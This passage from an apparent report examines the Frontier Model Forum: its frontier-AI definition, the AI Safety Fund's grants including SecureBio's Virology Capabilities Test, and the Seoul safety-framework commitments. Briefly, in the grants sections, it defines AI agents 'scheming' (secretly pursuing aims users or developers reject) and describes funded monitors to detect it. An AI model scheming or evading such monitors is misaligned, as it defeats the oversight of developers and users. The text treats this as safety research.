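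The definitions give the critics a better argument than the name does. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and no longer by its dangers. In July, the Forum's founders had written of models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The wording is too close to be a coincidence. British officials added "match or", which fixed the founders' definition, since it had excluded every released model. The Bletchley Declaration then used the British phrase.

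This is the best evidence that anything connected with the Forum influenced a text at Bletchley. A later passage matches a dated proposal, and officials said openly that they had built on definitions from companies and civil society. But on 26 July the Forum existed only as a press release from four companies, with no director or staff. Any of the four could have written the definition and sent it to London. The joint announcement may have made the wording look like an industry standard instead of one company's preference, which would be a small but real contribution.

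It is less clear how much the companies gained from the word "frontier". By concentrating on frontier AI, the government put the newest products of a few companies under scrutiny, which companies would not usually lobby for. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, said it had chosen the focus deliberately because these were the most capable models and could bring greater risk. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also found the choice understandable because such systems can behave unpredictably. Critics reply that talk of future dangers draws attention away from harm that companies are already causing. In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues ask who gets to define the agenda of frontier AI. The government chose the agenda at Bletchley, but it described its subject in language very close to the companies' own.

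### Secrecy and company dominance

Critics had been complaining about the guest list for weeks before the summit. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* reported that The Citizens, a campaign group, had repeatedly tried and failed to find out who was coming. The technology department replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far in advance. Abigail Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, argued that AI companies had an interest in shifting the discussion towards theoretical future risks.

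On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and several large trade union federations, sent Sunak an open letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced it for the groups behind it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories called Bletchley a closed-door event about systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. They wanted seats for people whom AI already affects, such as workers fired by an algorithm. After the Declaration came out, eleven organisations that did attend made a similar complaint about priorities in their own letter, according to Scientific American.

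The organisers replied that they had kept the summit small to allow a focused discussion, and had consulted more widely beforehand. The UK government counted 24 events before the summit, some with partners such as the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. The Forum is not among the partners the government names. Clifford defended the choice of companies in posts that Tech Monitor quoted. He wrote that the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk", so it made sense to invite the companies building the most powerful models. He denied that this was a way of letting the technology giants shut out competitors who came after them.

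The guest list partly supports the organisers. Academic and civil society organisations outnumbered industry ones by 46 to 40, and the industry guests included a German defence start-up and a British chip designer as well as the largest technology companies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that 20 of the 40 were headquartered in the United States, a large share but perhaps not surprising for this industry. Some critics also had more formal roles than the Forum did. Schaake, who told Scientific American that companies should not be able to capture the process, chaired the roundtable on risks to society. Its summary describes some of these risks as an existential threat to democracy and human rights.

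Headcounts are of little use for judging the second day, however. The session on testing was much smaller, and the government named the companies in it but not the civil society representatives who, according to its summary, also took part. The charge of company dominance is harder to dismiss for that day. The companies attended in their own names and did not need the Forum to get in.

The government only partly addressed the complaint about secrecy. By the eve of the summit, it had published the names of the organisations attending, but not those of their representatives. In January 2024, almost three months after the summit, the public still had no official record of who had gone to Bletchley for the Forum. The minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament in a written answer that a more detailed list would follow "in due course" and that his department was still checking it against data protection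 rules.

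## The AI Safety Fund: grants and results

Donors pledged money to the Forum's AI Safety Fund in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. By the end of 2025, the Fund had awarded about $9.2 million in 23 grants. One grant supported a test of how well AI models solve practical problems in virology. The leading AI companies now cite this test when they assess the risks of new models.

### Donors

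The Fund had eight donors. Four were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum. The other four were the David and Lucile Packard Foundation; the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds social uses of AI; Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Later lists replace Schmidt with Schmidt Sciences, a charity he co-founded. Two of the four outside donors had backed Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt invested in that round.

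The joint announcement that OpenAI published put the total at "over $10 million in initial funding". According to a footnote, the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed the money. The founders expected other partners to add to the total. More than two years later, the Forum listed the same eight donors.

Neither the announcement nor the Forum's later descriptions of the Fund gives any donor's share, so the four companies may have paid nearly all of it or less than half. The Forum's first tax return shows almost no income apart from membership dues, so the money for the first grants apparently never passed through the Forum's accounts.

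### Who chose the grantees

The founders chose the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit that manages joint projects for other organisations, to run the Fund. Meridian was to be supported by an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grant-making experience. The companies therefore planned to have a say in how Meridian spent the money, but the announcement did not specify how many seats they would have or whether the committee could overrule Meridian.

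For the first round, Meridian approached researchers itself instead of holding an open competition. It called them "solicited grantees" in an update reproduced in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). It also limited the Fund to research on deployed models, so grantees could not use the money to examine a model before its release. This spared the companies from having to open unreleased systems to outsiders. The limit was also practical, since few academics could have got access to such systems anyway.

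In late 2024, Meridian opened the second round to applicants, with calls for proposals on biosecurity, cyber security, the testing of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and synthetic content. The University of California, Santa Cruz passed the first two calls on to its researchers that December (UCSC, 2024). Applications closed in January 2025, and the Fund received more than 100.

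In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing down. According to a notice to applicants on the AI Safety Fund's home page, the Forum would take over and announce the results. The notice presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities as advantages. Until then, the Forum had stressed the Fund's independence. An earlier version of the Forum's web page *AI Safety Fund* described the Fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime", the name Meridian used for this work.

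The change removed the only intermediary between the donors and the companies' own association. The Forum's staff now manage the Fund, and they answer to a board on which each member company has a seat. The companies also had some influence under Meridian, through the advisory committee, but Meridian had no AI developers as members and no need to keep them happy once the Fund ended.

It is unclear who picked the second group of grantees. Meridian had the proposals for about five months before it announced its closure, and the Forum announced the winners about six months after that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits "a rigorous review process" without naming the reviewers or mentioning the advisory committee. Meridian's reviewers may have done most of the reviewing before the handover, or the Forum may have restarted the review.

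### Two rounds and an uneven sum

In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. The projects dealt with tests for biological risks, methods for handling dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI models.

In the second round, 11 recipients received more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000 each. The Forum made the awards in November 2025. It announced them on 11 December, almost eleven months after applications closed, which is a long wait in a field where several generations of models can come out in a year.

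| Second-round grantee | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents |
| California Institute of Technology | AI that detects biological threats based on protein mimics |
| Institute for Decentralized AI (Cosmos Institute) | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| FAR.AI | The gap between language models' safety and their attackers |
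| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cyber security with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | An "ICS" benchmark (probably industrial control systems) and a study of how much AI helps people |
| SecureBio | Agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber security risks from agents that can operate a computer |
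| University of Toronto | Sanctions as a way to regulate groups of agents |

The founders had promised to support researchers "from around the world", but all 11 of these recipients are based in the United States, Britain or Canada. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists synthetic content among the round's subjects, though none of the project titles is obviously about it.

The two rounds total about $9.2 million. On its current *AI Safety Fund* web page, the Forum calls the Fund a "$10 million+ initiative", which would leave at least $0.8 million. The figure in the annual report is $12 million, which would leave up to $2.8 million. Meridian must also have had running costs for about two years, and the Forum has not said whether they came out of the same money.

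In his opening letter to the annual report, Meserole gave a third figure, writing that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the Fund. That is about $0.8 million more than the total for the two rounds. Administrative costs could explain the gap, although Meserole described the money as research funding. So could grants made outside the two rounds. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, had several grants from the Forum in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* by Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who run the organisation and its AI team. They mention support for research on agents, for operational security and for follow-up work on earlier pilots. Only the research on agents clearly matches SecureBio's entry in the second round.

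An outsider cannot reconstruct the Fund's accounts from what the Forum has published, though none of this suggests that money has gone missing. The Forum plans to spend whatever remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Fund's best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The VCT is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers for comparing models. SecureBio wanted to know whether a model could help a scientist whose experiment had gone wrong. Older biology benchmarks mostly tested facts from textbooks and papers, but much of a laboratory scientist's competence comes from practical knowledge that colleagues pass on in conversation.

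SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the process. The team recruited 68 virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six. It found many of them at a virology conference, where the project was easier to explain than in a cold email. The virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

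Other experts then reviewed and edited every question. The reviewers and question writers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed those they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. The team excluded a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

For a human comparison, SecureBio asked expert virologists to answer only questions from the areas they had named as their specialities. They could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when SecureBio published the results in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

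| | Score on the VCT |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, part of a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities. The latest figure is from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio had access to OpenAI's model about three weeks before its release and tested a version without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers. It also left out questions the model refused to answer. The score therefore measures what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get less help.

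GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a second version of the test, which SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts such as clues in the wording. The matching scores suggest that shortcuts contributed little to the model's performance.

A human score of 22% seems low for a test that virologists wrote. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents the consensus of a few experts, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying it. Models have learned from the writing of thousands of specialists and seem to be good at reproducing what a group of them would agree on. If this is right, a team would be a fairer human comparison. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how well groups of experts do on the test.

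SecureBio also found a few questions on which several models consistently disagreed with the official answer. Some of these official answers may be wrong, in which case a perfect model would score below 100%. Such errors mattered little when the best models scored 30%, but they matter more as scores rise.

The more serious limitation is that the VCT tests whether a model can answer questions, which is different from doing an experiment. It covers standard methods that scientists routinely use for legitimate work, and SecureBio says the test does not measure how hazardous a model is. Ho and Berg (2025) argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that tests like this are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that can't answer the questions probably adds little danger, but one that answers them well may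 or may not be able to help an amateur, who would still need manual skill, equipment and a place to work.

In June 2025, the Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was also funding a laboratory study on that problem with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. Beginners would attempt a laboratory procedure with several steps, one group with help from a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. Ho and Berg thought this kind of experiment was necessary, and it costs far more than writing questions.

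### Other grants

Nemesys Insights, another first-round grantee, developed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework. It divides a biological attack into the steps an attacker would have to complete and collects about 1,000 prompts across those steps. A developer can then see at which steps its model gives the most help, which a single overall score such as the VCT's cannot show, and put safeguards there first.

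The project has been slower to reach the public. In 2024, Meridian promised that the results of funded research would be available on the Fund's website. In June 2025, the Forum wrote that the prompts and accompanying papers were still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous, and it repeated this in its annual report. At least one paper has come out since. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the first part of a series on the framework. The delay is understandable for prompts about biological weapons, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge the quality of the work.

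The second-round projects are more varied. Apollo Research, a London-based organisation that tests AI models for deception, is building monitors for scheming. An AI agent is scheming when it secretly pursues aims that its users or developers would not accept. The monitors are "black box", meaning they examine only what the agent writes and does, not the model's internal workings. In principle, a company could use one on a rival's agent, or a customer could use one on an agent it had bought.

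Morgan State University in Baltimore is comparing how people perform cyber security work with and without AI tools. The AI Safety Fund had requested "rigorous uplift studies" of this type in its 2024 call for proposals, *AISF Cybersecurity RFP*. Uplift is how much AI improves a person's performance. A benchmark that tests the model alone can underestimate or overestimate uplift, because a person may correct the model's mistakes or fail to understand its advice.

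### Who uses the results

SecureBio sent its findings to the major AI companies months before it published them. Chow describes their responses in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. xAI acknowledged the paper in a February 2025 risk management document and wrote that it would "potentially utilize" safeguards on virology questions. OpenAI said it had added new protections against biological risks to its latest models. Anthropic reported its models' scores but did not propose specific measures, and Google declined to comment.

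By June 2025, Ho and Berg counted the VCT among the three public benchmarks that AI companies used most often to assess biological risk. They considered it substantially more informative than the other two because it tests practical knowledge and its questions are harder. Mueller and Donoughe write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model documentation or risk frameworks. This is SecureBio's own account, but other documents support it. The change log of *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's safety documentation for that model, mentions a VCT evaluation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also uses the test.

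The Forum seems to have helped distribute the test as well as pay for it. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Any one of the founders could have afforded to commission 322 questions, but its rivals would have had less reason to trust the test or publish their scores on it. Membership was not essential, though, since xAI used the test without ever joining the Forum.

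Governments have made less visible use of the Fund's results. SecureBio briefed staff at the US government's AI institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and won a contract from it for research on biological risks. SecureBio is also part of a contract to supply biological tests to the European Union's AI Office. Mueller and Donoughe do not say whether either body used the VCT, and SecureBio could have supplied one of the several other tests it has developed. They report that speakers referred to the VCT throughout a US House committee hearing on AI and biosecurity.

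None of the summit declarations reflects the Fund's research, largely because of timing. Governments agreed the Bletchley text before the Fund had made any grants, and the Seoul texts about a month after it began awarding them. They negotiated the Paris statement before SecureBio published the VCT. Only the New Delhi Declaration could easily have drawn on the results, but it did not mention frontier AI.

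The second International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts wrote ahead of the New Delhi summit, comes closer. It reports that leading models outperform experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, a finding that almost certainly comes from the VCT. This is evidence that the Fund's work reached people who advise governments. But no government signed the report as policy, and the group could have found the VCT in the scientific literature without the Forum's help.

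### Token money

When the companies announced the Fund in October 2023, the technology news site TechCrunch treated it as a token sum. It was small compared with other spending on AI. Microsoft had reportedly agreed that January to invest about $10 billion in OpenAI, a thousand times the size of the Fund. The British government had given its AI taskforce an initial £100 million, roughly twelve times the size of the Fund. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were together spending enough on federal lobbying to match the Fund's original total in about a year.

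The philanthropic donors could have afforded more too. The McGovern Foundation made 149 grants worth $75.8 million in 2025, according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. The Fund's two rounds together total about an eighth of that amount.

Britain's AI institute is a closer comparison, because it also pays outside researchers. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports on the first grants from the institute's Alignment Project, which averaged £450,000. That is not much more than the Fund's second-round average, but Britain made far more grants. OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project in its own name, so at least one of the Forum's founders has also paid for outside safety research without going through the Forum.

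The VCT is a good reason not to dismiss the Fund for its size. Writing and checking questions is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a test that the whole industry uses. But other worthwhile work costs more, such as running laboratory trials with many participants or keeping a research team together for several years. Ten million dollars pays for little of either, and two rounds of grants since 2023 could not have given researchers a steady income.

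### Paying for one's own examiner

The more troubling complaint is about the Fund's independence. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a web page that discusses the Fund by name, argues that AI companies have incentives to speed up development and to prefer safety measures that improve their finances. The page apparently comes from another grant-maker, which has its own reasons to tell donors this, but the argument is reasonable because a company that pays for tests of its own products can steer the money towards questions it expects to answer well.

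The Forum replies that the money goes to independent researchers to enable "standardized, third-party evaluations". The VCT supports this and suggests that the fund does not exist to produce reassuring results. The test's main finding was that the donors' own products could outperform trained virologists at a task with obvious potential for misuse. SecureBio took this finding to the press, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told TIME that it would be "reckless" for companies not to have good safeguards in place within six months.

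SecureBio also had other funding, including a multi-year grant from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. But it now also licenses its tests to several AI companies and does paid projects for them. The Fund is only a small part of SecureBio's financial connection with the industry and is unlikely to be the main threat to its independence.

The choice of subjects is harder to defend. Biological weapons, cyber attacks and misbehaving agents are serious risks, but they are also the ones the Forum's members had already agreed to work on. None of the second-round projects is obviously about job losses, discrimination or the other present harms that critics wanted on the agenda at Bletchley. The donors could influence the research by deciding what the calls for proposals would cover, without interfering in any single grant.

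The Fund also has no power over what companies do with the tests. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to test too little or to report less danger than they find, since a bad result means extra safeguards and delays. They would trust tests more if outsiders such as SecureBio ran them. The Fund has paid for outsiders to write tests, but a company can still run the tests itself, decide which scores to publish, or ignore the tests. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told TIME that only "the companies that are most virtuous" were doing this work. He wanted governments to require an evaluation before every major release.

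The case for the Fund's independence was strongest while Meridian ran it, and the VCT dates from that period. The Forum will now decide which bottlenecks are urgent and who receives the remaining money to work on them. It could restore some independence without another outside administrator by naming outside reviewers and publishing how much each donor gave and each grantee received.

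## Seoul, May 2024: company commitments and the Forum's guidance on safety frameworks

At Bletchley, companies answered a British minister's request for safety policies, each in its own format. Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Forum did not sign the commitments, but over the next 15 months it published guidance on how to meet them.

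### The eight clauses

The main promises are in eight numbered clauses, which AGORA reproduces in full.

| Clause | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless it reduced them, and to check whether a model has crossed them |
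| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| VI | To assign people and resources to keeping the promises |
| VII | To report publicly on how it is carrying them out |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework, if they do |

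Clauses III and IV depend on the thresholds in clause II. A company should set these with advice from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, its home government. It should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations it would consider intolerable. A threshold can depend on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people will use it. Above all, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

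Clause IV contains the strongest promise. A company commits to keep developing or releasing a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The clauses on openness have wide exceptions. Under clause VII, a company can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, though it should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. Clause VIII includes the words "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders take part. The hosts did not assign anyone to check the frameworks, and companies can change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

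### Who wrote the text

Neither host government said who drafted the commitments. In its press release, the UK government credited Britain and South Korea with having "secured" them. The same release quotes the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong Ho, who gave the companies the leading role, describing the commitments as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments.

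*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight promises that companies made to the US government from July 2023. The introduction to the Seoul text contains the same eight in the same order, from red teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges, so whoever drafted it was almost certainly working from the White House document.

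The thresholds have a different history. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first pilot was that September. METR is a research non-profit that began as the model-testing team of the Alignment Research Center, which had promoted the approach before Bletchley. The UK government included the idea in its October 2023 paper on good practice, which described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being prepared to pause if those safeguards were not in place. Clauses II to IV contain the same sequence.

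By the time the Seoul summit opened, the Forum had published two issue briefs, one on red teaming and one on measuring the computing power used to train a model, but nothing specifically on safety frameworks. It took part in the summit, according to what appears to be its own August 2024 progress update, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum*. Someone from the Forum could have commented on drafts in private, but no dated Forum proposal matches a passage that later appeared in the commitments. METR and the British government, however, had each described the central idea months earlier.

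### Six members among the signatories

Six of the 16 signatories belonged to the Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta had joined the day before. Each signed in its own name, as did the ten companies outside the Forum: Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government later added 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia to the list, bringing the total to 20. The most recent addition was on 7 February 2025.

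Three signatories already had a safety framework, and all three were members of the Forum. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI had published a first version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. These companies were therefore promising to continue work that their competitors had yet to start. In the press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised the commitments for promoting practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

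The commitment to publish safety frameworks is probably the companies' largest visible influence on any of the summits, and it came from companies acting individually. Anthropic and OpenAI had each shown that a developer could publish a framework and continue operating, so the hosts could ask other developers for one. Neither company needed the Forum, and both had finished their first versions before it had more than one employee.

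*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum, questioned the value of the documents. It said people paid almost no attention to what the three existing frameworks contained or whether the companies were following them. Public discussion, it said, noted only that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had plans and other companies did not.

The number of plans grew slowly at first. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* named the same three companies and counted another 13 that intended to publish by February 2025. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers with a published framework. METR's list of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had 12 in December 2025. All six members of the Forum had published a framework, as had six of the 14 other signatories. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and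 three others had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

### The San Francisco conference

In November 2024, less than three months before the Paris summit, the British AI safety institute held a conference in San Francisco on how to write and apply the frameworks. Its co-host was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research institute from which the British government seems to have taken the term "frontier AI". According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), 100 people from companies, universities and civil society attended, and researchers presented 51 papers.

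The conference was mainly for the companies that had signed the commitments, but officials also invited outsiders. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), a reply to a British freedom of information request, names 44 of these outside organisations, including the Forum, METR, RAND, Mozilla, the EU's AI Office and the American nuclear regulator. The reply calls all 44 "signatories to the commitments", but none of them had signed. The department sent it on 7 October, before the conference, so the list shows whom the organisers expected and not necessarily who came.

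The organisers wanted people with hands-on experience of the research or of writing frameworks in companies, which suggests that they saw the Forum as a source of expertise. But they treated it as one source among 44. The Forum's members were signatories themselves and did not need it to speak for them. Companies could also get advice from others, such as GovAI, which gave some signatories feedback on their frameworks that year.

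### The Forum's guidance

The Forum published its first general guide to the frameworks, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, on 8 November 2024, a few weeks before the conference. The guide divides a framework into five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models against them, choosing safeguards, and governance. Footnotes match each part to the Seoul clauses it is meant to satisfy. The Forum described the guide as a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and accepted that other approaches might also meet the commitments.

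A company writing its first framework could use this as an outline. The brief is also more detailed than the Seoul text on some points. For example, the Forum suggested that a company state how often it will assess risks, such as each time a model's relevant capabilities have grown by a factor of two, four or six.

However, the Forum narrowed two other points that the governments had left open. The Seoul clauses cover "severe risks" in general. In its brief, the Forum told companies to analyse the risks from cyber attacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wrote that there was no broad consensus yet on other risks, such as increasingly autonomous systems. By June 2025, it had added autonomous behaviour as a third area of emerging agreement. This addition came later because the Forum writes only what every member will accept.

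The wording on stopping also changed. Under the Seoul text, a company that cannot reduce a risk enough will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the brief, the company takes "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has effective safeguards. Restricting is weaker than stopping, and the word "public" could allow a company to keep using a dangerous model internally. The Seoul wording covers the extreme case in which safeguards cannot work, though, while the brief covers the period before they are ready. The brief's summary also includes a commitment to pause. Even so, a company that copied the Forum's sentence would have promised less than it did in Seoul.

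Companies had three months to use the brief before the Paris deadline. The rest of the guidance came too late for the first versions of their frameworks but could influence later ones. The Forum published its paper on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, where it also hosted a side event on frameworks. According to its list of publications, four longer technical reports followed, on tests of dangerous capabilities (22 April), risk categories and thresholds (18 June), safeguards (30 June) and assessments by outsiders (4 August).

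Meserole wrote in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report that "we've played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". But the Forum's June 2025 technical report, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, dates the first frameworks to late 2023 and credits Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. Meserole could more accurately have written that the Forum helped to explain and organise an approach that others had pioneered.

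### From Seoul to Meta's thresholds

The rules on thresholds are a good test of the Forum's influence, because it wrote about them repeatedly and its members then had to put something specific in their own documents. Clause II leaves companies free to choose the type of threshold. In the February 2025 brief, Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Forum compared four:

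- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.
- A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its size. Aviation regulators set limits like this for catastrophic failures per flight hour. It is the most direct measure, but AI developers have too little data to calculate it reliably.
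- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. This was the most common type in the frameworks published by then.
- An outcome-based threshold starts with a catastrophe and describes the ways someone could use a model to cause it. The developer then tests whether its model would make one of those scenarios possible.

The Forum called capability thresholds "an effective compromise" because they are more closely tied to danger than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. It also considered outcome-based thresholds promising.

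In the June report, the Forum described two sequential thresholds. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. The second concerns the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and determines whether the developer can release the model or continue training it.

Meta's framework fits this sequence closely. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and works out threat scenarios that could lead to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one such scenario, a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. Meta then lists the capabilities an attacker would need from the model, which for a biological weapon might include "PhD level proficiency in biology". If a model has these capabilities, Meta rates the risk as moderate, high or critical. The rating takes into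 account how Meta plans to release the model, so a model that runs only on Meta's servers may be rated differently from one whose files anyone can download.

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, four days before the Forum's brief on thresholds and more than four months before the report on the two-step sequence. These dates rule out a sequence in which the Seoul text led to the Forum's guidance and the guidance led to Meta's framework. The brief cites Meta's framework as its source for outcome-based thresholds, so in this case the idea went from the member to the Forum.

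The same probably happened with the rules for deciding which risks belong in a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that under OpenAI's and Meta's criteria, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. In June 2025, the Forum listed four features that closely resemble all of these criteria except "measurable". It said the risk should be credible and severe, add to what is already possible, and lead to harm that could be sudden or irreversible.

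The Forum contributed a common vocabulary. Google calls its first type of threshold "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon calls it "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI call it "Capability Thresholds". The Forum explained that these all serve roughly the same purpose, which made the documents easier to compare, but it did not ask members to adopt the same limits.

It came closer to doing so for biology. In Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) set out an "emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold". The Forum had discussed the threshold with its members and outside biosafety experts,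 so it is more plausibly collective work than the two-step sequence is.

### Measuring risk against competitors

The June report also reveals a disagreement that the Forum did not settle, over what a developer should compare its model with. The standard could be fixed, such as the tools available in 2023, or it could be whatever is available at the time of release. A fixed standard is clear, but it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it. A moving standard avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no company ever crosses its threshold even as the total danger keeps growing.

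Forum members had chosen different solutions. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment, but it could reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a comparable system without comparable protections, provided it announced the change and confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm would not increase meaningfully. Google wrote that its use of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with tools already available.

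No company can solve this alone, because each is afraid of what the others will do. An association of most of the leading American developers could, in principle, get them to agree on a common minimum. The Forum suggested one possibility: developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current standard among their peers and share enough information for others to check. It left the matter as "an open question". The members had paid for a body that could describe their collective problem very well, but they had not authorised it to impose a solution. (It also could not have bound xAI or the Chinese developers, whatever its members had agreed.)

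### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, judged the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped adapt from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. One criterion, for example, is whether a company has defined the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological weapon.

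The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A topic the company never mentions gets 0%, and a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps gets 50%. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". Two researchers scored different parts of the frameworks, and two others reviewed the results for consistency.

| Company | Member of the Forum | Overall score |
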